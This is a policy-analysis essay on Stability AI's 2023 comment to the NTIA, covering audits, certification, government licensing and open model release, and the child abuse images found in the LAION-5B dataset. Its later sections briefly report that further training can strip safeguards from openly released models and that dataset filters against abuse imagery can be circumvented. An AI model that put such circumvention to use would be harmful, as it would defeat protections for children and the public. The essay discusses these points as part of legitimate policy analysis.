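# Stability AI's 2023 comment to the NTIA on AI accountability and open models

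## What was Stability AI responding to?

In June 2023 Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, sent a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. The NTIA had asked the public about AI accountability, meaning how the people who build or use AI can show that their systems deserve trust and what consequences they should face when the systems do not. This early federal consultation on the subject covered systems ranging from hiring software to chatbots. Stability AI let anyone download and alter its main models, so it could not monitor most of the people using them, and a rule written for a company that keeps its model on its own servers might not suit it.

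### The request for comment

The NTIA published its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) on 13 April and gave the public until 12 June to respond. It contains 34 questions, many with several parts, and commenters could skip any of them. The agency promised to draw on the answers in a report. In a press release after the deadline, NTIA (2023) compared the accountability mechanisms it had in mind to financial audits, which give outsiders a reason to trust a company's accounts.

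Much of the request concerns audits and assessments, terms that the NTIA noted had no settled meaning. People often used "assessment" for a firm's review of its own system and "audit" for an outsider's check against accepted benchmarks, but insiders and outsiders could do either. Here, "audit" means any examination of an AI system, by its maker or an outsider, against stated claims or criteria. The NTIA also distinguished "black box" audits, which outsiders carry out without the developer's help, from "white box" audits, in which the developer gives them substantial access to the model and the processes around it. The distinction matters for a company like Stability AI because publishing a model gives every outsider some of the access that a white-box auditor would otherwise have to request. But the NTIA thought the most useful audits would also examine governance and purpose, such as whether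 anyone had consulted the people a system affects, which outsiders can't learn from a downloaded model.

In question 18, the NTIA asked whether AI systems, especially higher-risk ones, should come with quality assurance certificates, which are formal statements by an authorised body that a system meets a standard. It warned that too narrow an audit could create a false sense of assurance, and that it might be impossible to write a consensus standard for some features of trustworthy AI.

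Several other questions were relevant to open developers. In question 15, the NTIA noted that AI supply chains often mix open-source and proprietary products, and that the finished application may be quite different from what the original developer had in mind. It asked where in the chain accountability efforts should focus, and how they could deal with uncertainty about where a model would end up. Question 7 raised the possibility that some accountability mechanisms might unduly burden innovation. Question 28 covered what audits cost and who should pay, which an independent programmer who shares a model for free would presumably answer differently from a large corporation.

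None of the NTIA's 34 questions mentions government licensing, meaning a rule that a developer needs official permission before building or releasing certain models. Yet a year later, in *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), the agency said it had asked about "regulatory requirements such as audits or licensing". The closest question is number 30, on what role government policy should have and what a federal AI law ought to contain. It was broad enough to cover licensing, and a number of commenters addressed the subject.

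The NTIA had no power to enact what commenters proposed. CGO (2023), a research group that filed its own comment, reminded the agency that it was not a regulator and that its eventual report would have persuasive value but no binding force. Commenters were therefore trying to influence advice that the White House, Congress or a regulator might later take up or ignore.

### Who answered

The NTIA counted over 1,440 distinct comments and says that one of its employees read every one. About 1,250 came from individuals writing for themselves. Roughly 175 came from organisations or from people writing in an institutional capacity. Of these, about 48% were from industry (including trade associations), 37% from non-profit advocacy groups and 15% from academic and other research bodies.

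Imbue, an AI company that also commented, did its own count. Its *Where are the good policy ideas?* counts 1,262 individuals and divides nearly all the other commenters among 76 non-profits, 27 academic groups, 52 corporations and 31 industry groups. The corporations and industry groups total 83, close to the 84 implied by the NTIA's figure of 48% of 175. The two counts differ more on non-profits, where the NTIA's percentage implies about 65. By either count, Stability AI was one of several dozen companies, and individuals outnumbered organizations by about seven to one.

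Two reviews of the comments differ on how far the institutions agreed. Sridhar and McComiskey, in *Spilling the Tea on AI Accountability*, reviewed a sample and reported an overwhelming consensus that self-regulation is better than government standard-setting. Imbue reviewed all the comments and found that corporations and industry groups mostly pushed for self-regulation, while non-profits and academics wanted enforceable legal standards. Imbue's account is more believable because it covers more of the comments, and because Sridhar and McComiskey worked for BBB National Programs, which has its own accountability programmes to promote. Even they found open disagreement over whether audits should be compulsory and whether the government should license high-risk systems.

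### Stability AI in mid-2023

Stable Diffusion generates images from written prompts. Stability AI and research partners released it in 2022, building on research published by university teams in Europe. In a paper for a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, Stability AI (2023) claimed that by some measures developer interest in Stable Diffusion had grown faster than in any open software project in recent history. The measure was "stars" on the code-sharing site GitHub, which are more like bookmarks than a count of users. Two months later, the company's head of public policy repeated the claim with "many" in place of "any" in *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, his written testimony to another Senate subcommittee (Brooks, 2023). He also put the company's community at over 200,000 active creators and developers. Even by the weaker claim, Stability AI was one of the most prominent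 developers of open models.

Its language models were much less imposing. In 2023 the company released the first StableLM models, with three billion and seven billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers that are adjusted during training to make a model's output match the examples, and they determine how the model behaves. Most of them are weights, which set how strongly each of the model's many small computing units affects the others. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, 25 times as many as the larger StableLM. Stability AI presented small size as an advantage because ordinary developers could train such models on widely available hardware and users could run them on their own devices.

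Besides publishing free model weights, Stability AI made money by running applications and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let customers use its models on computers it supplied, and by adapting models for partner organisations. It told the senators that this partner work helped to sustain its open research. Free weights attract developers, some of whom will later want hosting or a custom model, so a rule that made open release slow or expensive would have hurt the business directly. The company therefore had a commercial interest in defending openness, which is a reason to check its arguments with some care, though hardly a reason to dismiss them.

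Stability AI favoured some caution as well as speed. On 22 March 2023 its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Writing to the senators in May, Mostaque described it as a call for "greater caution in the development of powerful AI models", a milder description than its title, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. He noted that few other AI chief executives had signed. Signing may have been a smaller sacrifice for Stability AI than for a rival, since a seven-billion-parameter model was too small to be considered a giant experiment. But it shows that the company's leadership publicly accepted that some models could be dangerous.

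In early May 2023, the White House announced that Stability AI and other leading developers would open their models to public testing at DEF CON 31, a large hacker conference that summer. According to the NTIA, thousands of participants would examine how well the models aligned with two federal documents, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework. Stability AI had agreed to this form of outside evaluation about a month before the NTIA's deadline for comments.

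### Open models, closed models and two kinds of licence

Stability AI used "open model" to mean one whose code and weights anyone could obtain. Stable Diffusion is the obvious example. Brooks told the Senate in July that the company published both code and weights so that creators and developers could adapt its models freely. One common way to adapt a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on additional data to suit it to a task. A hospital, for example, could fine-tune an open language model on its own records without sending them to anyone.

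The same testimony describes closed models as programs that third parties can neither inspect nor adapt. Stability AI's *Grassroots innovation in open models*, a paper on the European Union's AI Act, gives OpenAI's GPT-4 as an example. "Cannot inspect" is a little strong, since outsiders can send a closed model questions and study the answers, as in a black-box audit. But they cannot examine its internals or run their own copy.

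Stability AI's definition of an open model leaves out training data. Stable Diffusion learned from a public dataset (a filtered subset of two billion captioned images from LAION-5B), and the company praised open datasets. But in written answers that August, *Response to questions from Senator Tillis for Mr. Ben Brooks*, Brooks (2023) accepted that developers may choose to keep their datasets closed. A model can therefore meet the definition even if nobody outside the company knows exactly what data it learned from, which limits what an auditor can learn from the weights alone.

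Open release also changes who can answer for a model. Policy documents usually separate the developer, who builds or adapts a model, from the deployer, who uses it in a product or a decision. With a hosted service, the two are in regular contact and the developer can intervene. Brooks described filters on Stability AI's own applications and APIs that blocked unsafe prompts and images, and watermarks that could mark an image as machine-made. None of this covers someone who downloads the weights. He said the original developer may have no financial or contractual relationship with those who customise or deploy an open model. Question 15 of the NTIA's request was about this situation.

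The word "licence" can mean two different things. One is a use licence, the contract terms under which a developer publishes a model. Stable Diffusion came with one called OpenRAIL (Open Responsible AI License), which forbids unlawful, exploitative or misleading uses. Stability AI chose those terms itself and didn't need any official's approval.

The other sense is government licensing, where a developer needs permission before releasing a model. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), filed on the same docket and dated 12 June, suggested that registration and licensing requirements might be necessary for future foundation models (large general-purpose models) that carry significant risks. The two senses are easy to confuse in Stability AI's own writing. When Stability AI listed "licensing" in May among the ways to reduce risk before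 resorting to regulation, it must have meant terms like OpenRAIL's, because a government permit is regulation.

### The comment and what survives of it

Stability AI's comment is in docket NTIA-2023-0005 on Regulations.gov, where the NTIA posted the submissions and an index (document NTIA-2023-0005-1452) that matches commenters' names to their comment numbers. Several searches found no copy of the comment's text, and its exact date, signatory, length and number within the docket are unconfirmed.

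Judging from other documents, the comment most likely reached the NTIA by the 12 June deadline. It was at least twelve pages long, since *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), the full version of the NTIA's report on the consultation, cites page 12. The signatory could well have been either Mostaque, who signed the May letter to the Senate, or Ben Brooks, who gave the July testimony and the August answers. Stability AI later sent the NTIA another comment, on models with widely available weights, and named Brooks as the contact. That comment answers a different request and is no substitute for the 2023 text.

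The company's own reference to the filing is in a footnote to Brooks's August answers. Brooks wrote that users should know when they are dealing with AI that generates content or makes significant decisions. In support, he cited "our submissions" to the NTIA and the White House science office, along with the May Senate paper, which he listed under the title of its announcement, Stability AI's *Advocating for Open Models in AI Oversight*. The footnote is decent evidence that the comment favoured telling users when they are dealing with AI, but little evidence of what else it said.

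The rest of the company's positions have to come from the May paper and the August answers, with the July testimony adding how it released its models. The paper and the answers are good evidence of what Stability AI thought, since one came before the comment and the other after, both within about two months of it. Where both make the same request, it would be surprising if the comment had said the opposite. A point that appears in only one of them is weaker evidence. The audiences also differed. The company was writing to senators, who could legislate and who had asked about AI oversight in general or about copyright, while the NTIA had asked 34 questions about accountability mechanisms. The comment may well go into detail on audits that neither Senate document contains.

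## What did Stability AI propose on audits, assessments and certification?

Two citations in the NTIA's 2024 report show part of what the comment covered. The report cites page 12 on the voluntary release of documents such as model cards, which describe a model's intended uses, performance, training data and limits. It also quotes page 15, where Stability AI described DEF CON, the hacker conference where it had agreed to public testing, as an example of "collaborative efforts to incentivize evaluation and reporting in an unregulated environment".

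Both passages describe things developers do without being legally required to. The rest of the comment may differ, because Goodman chose passages that suited her own subjects. She put the DEF CON sentence in a footnote on red-teaming, in which outsiders attack a system to find its flaws. And "unregulated" could be a description of the United States in June 2023 rather than praise. The company says more in its two Senate documents, where it accepts compulsory audits in some cases.

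### The May proposals

In the paper it sent to the Senate in May, Stability AI (2023) argued that AI has no single "gatekeeper". It distinguished seven kinds of actor and noted that one firm may fill several of these roles, or a different firm may fill each. It made five suggestions, four mainly about particular actors and the fifth about the government. The table matches the actors with the suggestions.

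| Actor | Role | What Stability AI suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Compute provider | Supplies the computing power to train or run large models | Report large-scale training and use |
| Dataset aggregator | Assembles the data for a model's initial training | Nothing specific |
| Model developer | Trains a new model, or trains a custom one from an existing model | Follow security guidelines, if the model meets set criteria for serious risk |
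| Service provider | Gives applications access to a model, with the computing power to query it | Adopt standards for labelling AI content |
| Application developer | Builds the product that people use | Disclose the use of AI, get consent before collecting data for training, adopt labelling standards, and meet performance and audit requirements in high-risk uses |
| User | Generates information or content | Nothing specific |
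| Other platform | Spreads the content, as social media sites do | Use the labels when recommending and moderating content |

Stability AI phrased most of these proposals as things authorities "may consider", so they are more like options than draft legislation. It reasoned that larger models may carry a greater risk of misuse, and that cloud providers can notice the large amount of computing needed to train them. It wanted policies that would encourage providers to report such training, and cited an article in the European Parliament's draft AI Act as an example, but it did not propose a threshold for reporting. The reports were meant to inform later policy. They would not cover a developer that trained models in its own data centre, because no cloud provider would be involved.

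Stability AI's suggestion on powerful models is hard to reconcile with open release. The company accepted that "extremely powerful models may require additional safeguards to prevent serious misuse", such as operational and information security guidelines. But information security for a model largely means stopping people from stealing its weights, which is pointless if the developer publishes them. A model dangerous enough to need the guidelines would presumably be too dangerous to release openly. The company didn't say so in May, but its later submission to the NTIA, *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (Stability AI, 2024), came closer. It acknowledged that where the danger is a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a single theft or misuse could be unacceptable, and that regulators might then focus on any weights without heightened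 security.

Stability AI's suggestion on applications is the closest to the NTIA's subject. It suggested that regulators could set evaluation criteria and requirements for reliability, interpretability, and audits or other assurance when AI is used for financial, medical or legal advice, or in administrative decisions. This is a real concession to compulsory auditing, but it applies to the finished application, and most of the burden would fall on other companies when they built on Stability AI's free weights.

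Finally, the company wanted the government to speed up work on evaluation frameworks, pay for public computing and test facilities, and consider funding or buying a public foundation model. The evaluation frameworks matter most for accountability because auditors need criteria to audit against. Goodman found commenters divided on whether independent audits were possible before people had agreed on those criteria. The public model would be trained on trusted data and have public oversight, and organisations across the country could use it. Funding or buying one might also have made the government a large customer for a company like Stability AI.

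### What the company already did voluntarily

Stability AI asked policymakers to consider the full range of other measures before turning to regulation, and gave its own as examples. It removed potentially unsafe images from the training data for the versions of Stable Diffusion that it developed alone. Unlike the filters on its hosted services, this measure still applies when someone downloads the weights, because the model was not trained on those images. The company also invited artists to opt out of future training, and worked to reduce duplicates in the data so that the model would be less likely to reproduce particular works.

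Stability AI's labels for AI-made images were less portable, because in May 2023 they came from its hosted services. By 2024, according to Stability AI, its open code libraries included watermarking modules by default so that other deployers could easily use them. Being easy to use doesn't make a watermark hard to remove, however. Goodman notes that watermarking often depends on keeping some information secret, which may be impossible if open-source systems are to embed and recognise the marks.

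Anyone who downloads a model's weights can also read its model card. In 2024 the company described these cards as a way to disclose known risks and limitations so that deployers could decide what further precautions to take. The developer writes the card, so a deployer has to trust it or repeat the tests. An audit could help. Goodman describes a basic kind that checks only whether a system performs as its maker claims, and a model card could supply those claims. She points out that such checks suit yes-or-no findings and that consumer protection law often provides remedies for false claims. Neither Senate document connects model cards to audits in this way, though the comment might have.

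### How much risk, and who decides?

The May paper lists six factors for judging a model's risk: its size, how much material it can take in at once (its "context window"), the quality of its training data, the computing power available to it, whether someone has customised it, and whether it connects to other systems. A model that can publish to social media or move money may be riskier than the same model running in isolation. Stability AI wanted assessors to weigh the factors together but gave no scores or cut-offs, so two careful assessors could rate the same model differently.

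A developer knows the first three factors when it releases a model, but the other three depend mostly on whoever runs it. This supports the company's view that a single check at release isn't enough. It also means that nobody can finish assessing an open model until someone deploys it, and then perhaps only the deployer has all the facts.

The six factors leave out the model's purpose, even though the suggestion on applications depends on it. By August, purpose had become the main consideration. Brooks told the Senate that an AI system's risk depends on what people use it for and where, and that requirements should be proportional to that risk. A system used in healthcare, finance, education or public administration might have to meet stricter rules on reliability, interpretability and assurance than one with a less serious use.

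He also asked that oversight frameworks avoid "prescribing a single means of compliance", which might be ineffective or go out of date. A regulator could, for example, set a maximum error rate for a medical chatbot and let its maker choose how to reach it. This is sensible in a field that changes so quickly, as long as someone sets the maximum. Goodman warns about standards that specify how to measure a risk but not how much of it is acceptable. A company can meet such a standard and still have a system that is too risky.

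Brooks went further on training data than the May paper, which had no suggestion for the people who assemble datasets. He wrote that datasets should be assessed for safety, bias and suitability before training, and that model developers should screen them for unsafe content, bias and opt-outs. He called independent auditing "one way" to promote scrutiny, so he wasn't asking for it to be compulsory, though regulators might add requirements in sensitive fields. An auditor could still examine a closed dataset under a confidentiality agreement, but Brooks didn't say whether developers should have to allow it.

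### Were existing laws enough?

Senator Thom Tillis asked whether existing law was sufficient for transparency and record keeping by AI companies. Brooks answered more broadly that "existing frameworks are sufficient to address emerging challenges in AI". He pointed to the Federal Trade Commission Act, which applies across sectors, to specialised regulators such as those for medicines and securities, and to product liability. He wrote that regulators had the legal tools but perhaps not enough resources. He recommended that Congress conduct a rapid "gap analysis" before legislating further, to find where regulators lacked powers, money or staff.

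Brooks can't have meant "sufficient" literally, because he also asked Congress to look for gaps in the law. In the same answers, he suggested that policymakers consider disclosure duties for application developers, consent rules for training data and stronger laws against deepfakes. In 2024 the company identified a gap, writing that federal law imposed no criminal liability for intentionally distributing intimate images of someone without their consent.

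A more plausible reading is that existing agencies could handle most *deployed* AI if they had enough staff, and that Congress should identify the gaps in their coverage before writing a general AI law. That position is reasonable, but it may overestimate the agencies' legal powers. Goodman quotes Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, who wrote in the same month as Brooks that many agencies lacked the authority to require companies to retain their data and models, or to subpoena them. Agencies without these powers would struggle to conduct audits.

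Even on this reading, the August answer doesn't fit well with the May suggestion on powerful models. In May the company was worried about malicious states and other groups misusing a highly capable model. If a developer publishes such a model and a stranger abuses it, the medicines regulator has no obvious role. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because an existing agency could write security guidelines without a new law. But a developer could ignore voluntary guidelines, and making them binding would probably take new legal authority. Brooks may have been thinking only about the senator's narrower question, or the company may have become less keen on special rules for powerful models by August, but the two documents don't show which.

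### A bank's chatbot

Both Senate documents use the example of a regulated financial institution that customises a model for analysis, decision making or customer support. Stability AI argued that an open model lets the institution audit performance and train on sensitive data without handing its data or control to a supplier. Neither document discusses what happens if the model fails. For example, a bank might download an open language model, fine-tune it on old customer conversations and put it on its website to give advice about savings accounts.

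Under Stability AI's proposals, the original developer would already have screened the training data and would probably have published a model card. If it had rented enough computing power, the cloud provider might have reported the training run. The proposals set no threshold, so it's hard to know whether training a model with seven billion parameters would have been large enough to report. The bank's fine-tuning would take far less computing power and would almost certainly go unreported.

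The bank plays more roles than it might expect. In the May paper, training a custom model from an existing one makes it a model developer. It is also the application developer and, if it runs the chatbot on its own servers, the service provider. It would therefore have most of the work to do:

- read the model card and decide whether the model suits the job
- screen its own fine-tuning data, and probably get customers' consent to use their conversations
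- test the finished chatbot for reliability
- meet whatever audit and interpretability requirements its regulator sets for financial advice
- tell customers that they are dealing with AI.

Under the proposals, the regulator would decide whether the bank's own staff could carry out the audit or an outsider would have to.

Suppose the chatbot tells a customer that she can withdraw her savings early without a penalty, and she loses $2,000 and complains to the bank. Stability AI would probably have agreed with her. In 2024 it used a misleading financial chatbot as an example of the risks it considered greatest in the short term, and wrote that deployers "bear significant responsibility" for meeting the standards of their field. It would be right to hold the bank responsible if it had trained the chatbot on out-of-date account terms.

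Responsibility is much less clear when the fault came with the weights. For example, the original training data might contain a systematic error about savings accounts that the model card doesn't mention. The bank could test the chatbot conscientiously and still miss the error, and it couldn't check the dataset if the developer had kept it closed. In 2024 Stability AI wanted "ordinary product liability principles" to decide such cases, taking into account the relationships between the parties. But the developer may have no relationship with the bank beyond the use licence, and may not know that the bank has its model. A court would still have to work out how much responsibility each of them bears. Goodman lists how to share legal responsibility among the key players as one of the issues on which the comments showed a need for more clarity.

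Stability AI said one advantage of local deployment was that no supplier could change a model without the deployer knowing. For the same reason, a developer that discovers an error can't correct the bank's copy. The May paper doesn't propose any way for the bank to report the failure to the developer or to warn other banks that have built on the same weights.

Finance has a partial answer to this kind of problem. Goodman explains that firms such as payroll processors supply audited reports on their own controls, which their clients rely on. The AI equivalent would be an independent audit of the base model that every bank that downloaded it could use. It is unclear who would pay for the audit, since the developer gives the model away.

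### What is missing on certification

The company's surviving statements are least helpful on certification. The May paper doesn't mention it, and neither do Brooks's answers about oversight and record keeping, although the NTIA had asked directly about quality assurance certificates. Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing open models, organised its comment around the NTIA's questions and discussed the purpose of certifications, audits and assessments under the first one. Stability AI may have done something similar in the fifteen or more pages it sent.

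Stability AI would presumably have opposed a compulsory certificate for base models. Goodman treats mandatory certification before release as a form of licensing, and by 2024 the company firmly opposed any requirement for official approval before a developer released a model. A voluntary certificate, or a compulsory one for finished systems such as the bank's chatbot, could fit with what the company told the Senate. It is also unclear from the Senate documents who would issue certificates, who would check that auditors were competent and independent, or who would pay.

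Open models are also harder to certify because a certificate may not remain valid after fine-tuning. The bank has changed the weights, so a certificate for the original model no longer describes the one its customers are using. Requiring a new certificate for every altered version could be too expensive for the independent developers Stability AI wanted to protect, but the bank's customers would learn very little from a certificate that covered only the base model.

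## Why did it defend open models against licensing, and does the case hold?

In May 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft asked the US government to license some of the most advanced AI models, including their own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed licensing in testimony to Congress, and Microsoft endorsed the proposal a week later. Stability AI published its models for anyone to run, so a licensing requirement would have affected it differently from OpenAI and Microsoft.

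### The licensing proposals

Microsoft's *Governing AI*, a policy paper from 25 May, proposes requiring developers to get a licence to train or deploy a "highly capable" model. A developer would have to notify the regulator before large training runs, look for dangerous capabilities, and have internal and outside experts test the model before release. Licensed models could run only in licensed data centres and would be monitored after release. Microsoft wanted the rules to cover a small number of models at the frontier and exempt other developers.

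Stability AI's seven-billion-parameter language model would almost certainly have fallen below the plan's licensing threshold. Above that threshold, the plan would in effect have ruled out open release, because nobody can keep published weights inside licensed data centres or monitor everyone who runs them. Open developers could have kept publishing only models that were behind the frontier.

In its comment to the NTIA, OpenAI supported licences for creating models likely to be more capable than those "previously shown to be safe". Licensees might have to assess risks before deployment and adopt strong security, and licensing the companies that supply computing power could help with enforcement. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, also backed licensing in its comment. Under its version, a company would have to demonstrate that a frontier model was safe before releasing it, as drug makers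 must for their products. The Center thought that start-ups and open-source developers would "likely be unaffected", since the proposals covered only a handful of systems such as GPT-4. Anthropic (2023) asked that developers be required to register their plans with the government before training a model, and to have outsiders attack it to find its flaws before release.

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, also wanted to leave open models alone, but his reasons were much less favourable to them than Stability AI's. His *NTIA Comment on AI Accountability Policy* (2023) argued for reserving licences and external audits for the most powerful systems, especially those not yet built. He thought open-source models were "intrinsically resistant to regulation" and already good enough to make convincing deepfakes, so protection would have to come from defensive technology.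 He also worried that regulating existing models would push investment towards larger and more dangerous ones.

Hugging Face, which had a large stake in openness, warned against mechanisms that would "enshrine the role of a few companies" in shaping AI. But it was fairly comfortable with regulation, and expected accountability rules to speed up development if small and medium-sized developers got help with compliance. It also wanted duties at every stage, from data collection to deployment, rather than only at deployment.

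By September, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed legislating a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. Stability AI had addressed its May paper to the two senators. Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023) supported their proposal.

### How far Stability AI objected

In its May paper, Stability AI warned that "overbroad rules could eliminate the open innovation" it considered essential, but accepted that extremely powerful models might need extra safeguards. It did not object to government licensing by name. The paper is dated 13 May, a few days before Altman's testimony, so the warning can't have been a reply to him. In August, Brooks objected to "one size fits all" requirements that treat every developer as a well-funded corporation. He thought they could discourage independent developers from contributing to research or sharing their work.

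The company addressed licensing explicitly in late 2023, when Brooks's *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* urged "caution in the development of mandatory disclosure, notification, audit, or licensing requirements", arguing that they would fall hardest on people who share or contribute to open models. This stops short of opposition, but it is surprisingly broad, since the company had earlier been willing to consider compulsory disclosure and audits for some applications. The June comment to the NTIA came after licensing had become a prominent proposal and may well have dealt with it directly, but the explicit resistance on record dates from months later.

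Put together, the company's argument runs roughly as follows:

- Outsiders can inspect an open model, whereas with a closed one they may have to trust the developer.
- Organisations that run an open model themselves keep control of their data and of the model.
- Small firms can compete, because they can adapt an existing model instead of paying to train one.
- Rules written for large companies would deter the independent developers who build and improve open models.
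- Policymakers should therefore promote open models, match requirements to risk, and avoid broad rules.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the four premises. Three describe benefits of openness and the other a drawback of regulation, but none concerns how much harm open release might cause. Someone could accept all four and still want a licence for a sufficiently dangerous model. Stability AI needed a further premise, that the harm is small enough or that other measures can contain it.

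### Inspection without understanding

Reading a model's weights doesn't reveal what the model will do. Brooks conceded this in late 2023, writing that models can "reason" in unfamiliar or mistaken ways, and that the difficulty of explaining their outputs is a major limitation when people use AI for consequential decisions. He expected standardised performance tests to be essential.

But inspection can mean testing as well as reading. A researcher with the weights can run as many tests as she can afford, retrain the model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, and try a fix, all without the developer's permission. Stella Biderman, another developer of open models, went further in a statement to the Senate, arguing that questions about reliability, controllability and transparency are "very easy to answer" in open-source work. "Very easy" is hard to reconcile with Brooks's concession,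 but such questions do seem easier to answer there.

A better objection is that researchers can inspect a model without its developer publishing it. The NTIA explained in its 2024 report that the access an evaluator needs depends on the question. Inputs and outputs may be enough to find unlawful discrimination, while judging what a malicious user could do with a large language model may take much more. A developer can give vetted researchers such access through an API without giving it to everyone. In a comment by Stanford HAI (2023), researchers at Stanford and Princeton asked for public evaluations that would include closed models. Those evaluations would also reduce the advantage Stability AI claimed for open models.

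Supporters of openness can reply that someone has to grant this access. The NTIA listed obstacles to it, including the risks of a company suing researchers for breach of contract or copyright and of exposing trade secrets or personal data. Researchers could study Stable Diffusion without asking permission, so in 2023 openness was a practical route to scrutiny that many closed developers didn't offer. This is a good reason to value open models, but an equally good reason to require closed developers to admit auditors.

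### Control, competition and the threshold

The claim about data control is the strongest of the four, and the bank with its own chatbot would benefit from that control. But everyone else who downloads the model gets the same protection, so Stability AI could not see a fraudster's prompts either.

Competition is another real benefit of open models. Brooks cited OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train, which is far more than a small firm could pay. OpenAI and Microsoft, which supported licensing, could easily afford to comply with it, although that doesn't make the proposal wrong. But a free model that helps start-ups will also help people who want to misuse it, so the benefit to competition doesn't settle whether open models are safe.

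More competition could even reduce safety. The Center for AI Safety thought licensing could relieve the pressure on companies to race ahead and cut corners. This concern applies mainly to firms at the frontier, not to a small company fine-tuning someone else's model for dentists. It would apply to Stability AI only if the company tried to catch up with the frontier firms.

Open models can also concentrate the market. Stanford HAI warned of "algorithmic monoculture", in which many products depend on a single asset and a fault in it spreads to all of them. Brooks, quoting an outside estimate, told the Senate that the Stable Diffusion family was behind up to 80% of all AI-generated images. Even if thousands of independent developers built the applications that produced those images, a flaw in the underlying model would have reached most of the applications.

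Whether a licence would deter independent developers depends almost entirely on which models need one. If the government had required a licence for every model, a student publishing a fine-tuned image generator might have needed a lawyer, and many students would have given up. The actual proposals of 2023 would not have affected that student. So Stability AI was right about broad rules, but its argument had little force against a licence confined to a few frontier models.

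A licensing threshold might not keep small developers exempt, however. Microsoft suggested starting with the computing power used in training, then moving to a test of capabilities. It acknowledged that the computing threshold was imperfect and would probably not last, because better algorithms let developers achieve the same performance with less. Hammond wanted regular updates for the same reason. A threshold set permanently at GPT-4's capabilities would exempt small developers at first but cover them once such models became cheap. If the regulator kept raising the threshold, it would have to decide each time that models it had considered dangerous were now safe to publish. Stability AI had reason to fear a regime that began narrowly, but the more direct remedy was to argue over the threshold and how to revise it.

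### Safeguards after release

A company that hosts a model can change its filters, limit how much each customer generates, or shut the service down. Once it publishes the weights, it can remove its own download page but can't delete other people's copies. This is the main difference between open release and most other product decisions, and none of Stability AI's four premises addresses it.

In late 2023 Brooks answered with four "lines of defense". Developers can make a model safer before release, deployers can filter prompts and outputs, the law can punish users who misuse it, and other AI systems can detect harmful content or software flaws. He admitted that "no mitigation is watertight" and relied on the combined effect of all four.

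These safeguards are much weaker against someone who runs a private copy with bad intentions. The hosted filters don't apply, and someone willing to break the criminal law probably won't worry about breaching a use licence. Authorities can still enforce the law if they find the offender, and social media platforms can still try to detect the result. The developer's only measures that go out with every copy are the changes it made before release, and another developer may be able to undo some of those with further training.

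A common proposal for preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is to remove pictures of children from the training data. In 2026, Ana-Maria Cretu and colleagues tested defences of this kind in text-to-image models and found that people could get round them, according to CISPA's *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*. Stability AI's filter instead removed unsafe images, not all images of children. Still, the finding weakens the hope that filtering training data could prevent most abuse once the hosted filters are gone.

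### The images in LAION-5B

The best-documented test of Stability AI's claims about scrutiny involves LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than 5.85 billion entries. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on a filtered subset of it. LAION, the German non-profit that assembled the dataset, stresses that it contains links to images on the public web, not the images themselves, and that LAION ran its own filters for illegal content before releasing it.

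In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. The researchers examined more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). They mainly used tools such as PhotoDNA, which compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. The researchers didn't view the abuse content. They reported matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where it could.

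404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being Cleaned of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024) reports that researchers found more than 3,000 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material, 1,008 of which outsiders validated. The validated images are a tiny share of the dataset, but the real number could be considerably higher, because fingerprint matching finds only images that someone has already catalogued, and the 32 million entries checked are about half of one per cent of the total. The counts also don't show how many of the images survived Stability AI's filtering.

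The discovery supports openness, since outsiders could examine LAION-5B without asking any company for permission. If a developer had assembled the same links privately, the images might never have been found. Human Rights Watch (2024) later used the same access to find personal photographs of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in the dataset. Nobody had agreed to supply these photographs for AI training, and a filter for abuse imagery would not be expected to remove them.

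Thiel's discovery is stronger evidence for open datasets than for open models, though, because Stability AI would call a model open even if its training data were secret. Thiel found the images by searching the dataset, and finding them with only the weights would have been much harder.

The timing hurts the company's case more, because Stable Diffusion had been out for more than a year when the study appeared. Public scrutiny exposed the problem only after developers had trained models on the data and the public had downloaded them. The fingerprinting tools also didn't require publication. LAION or a model developer could have used them before training, as the Observatory recommended for future datasets.

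LAION withdrew the dataset and worked with child-protection organisations to clean it. In August 2024 it released Re-LAION-5B, a new version with 2,236 links removed (LAION, 2024). Nobody could correct the existing models in the same way. When the study came out, Thiel urged legitimate platforms to stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion that had no safeguards and that people often used to make abusive images (Fortune, 2023). But one older, lightly filtered version remained easy to download for another eight months, until the company Runway removed it from Hugging Face, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway described the removal as planned retirement of models it no longer maintained, but it could not delete copies that people had already saved.

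Stability AI has a partial defence. Its May 2023 claim to have filtered unsafe images covered only the versions of Stable Diffusion that it developed alone, and in 2024 it pointed out that Runway had released version 1.5, one of the models trained on LAION-5B. But this defence also shows how little control a company has over an open family of models. The public may treat every version as Stable Diffusion, regardless of which company released it or how carefully that company filtered the data.

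Microsoft's licence probably wouldn't have prevented any of this, because it was meant for models like GPT-4, and Stable Diffusion was a modest image generator that people could run at home. An independent audit of the dataset before training would have been much more useful. Brooks had suggested such audits four months before the study appeared.

### How much harm does openness add?

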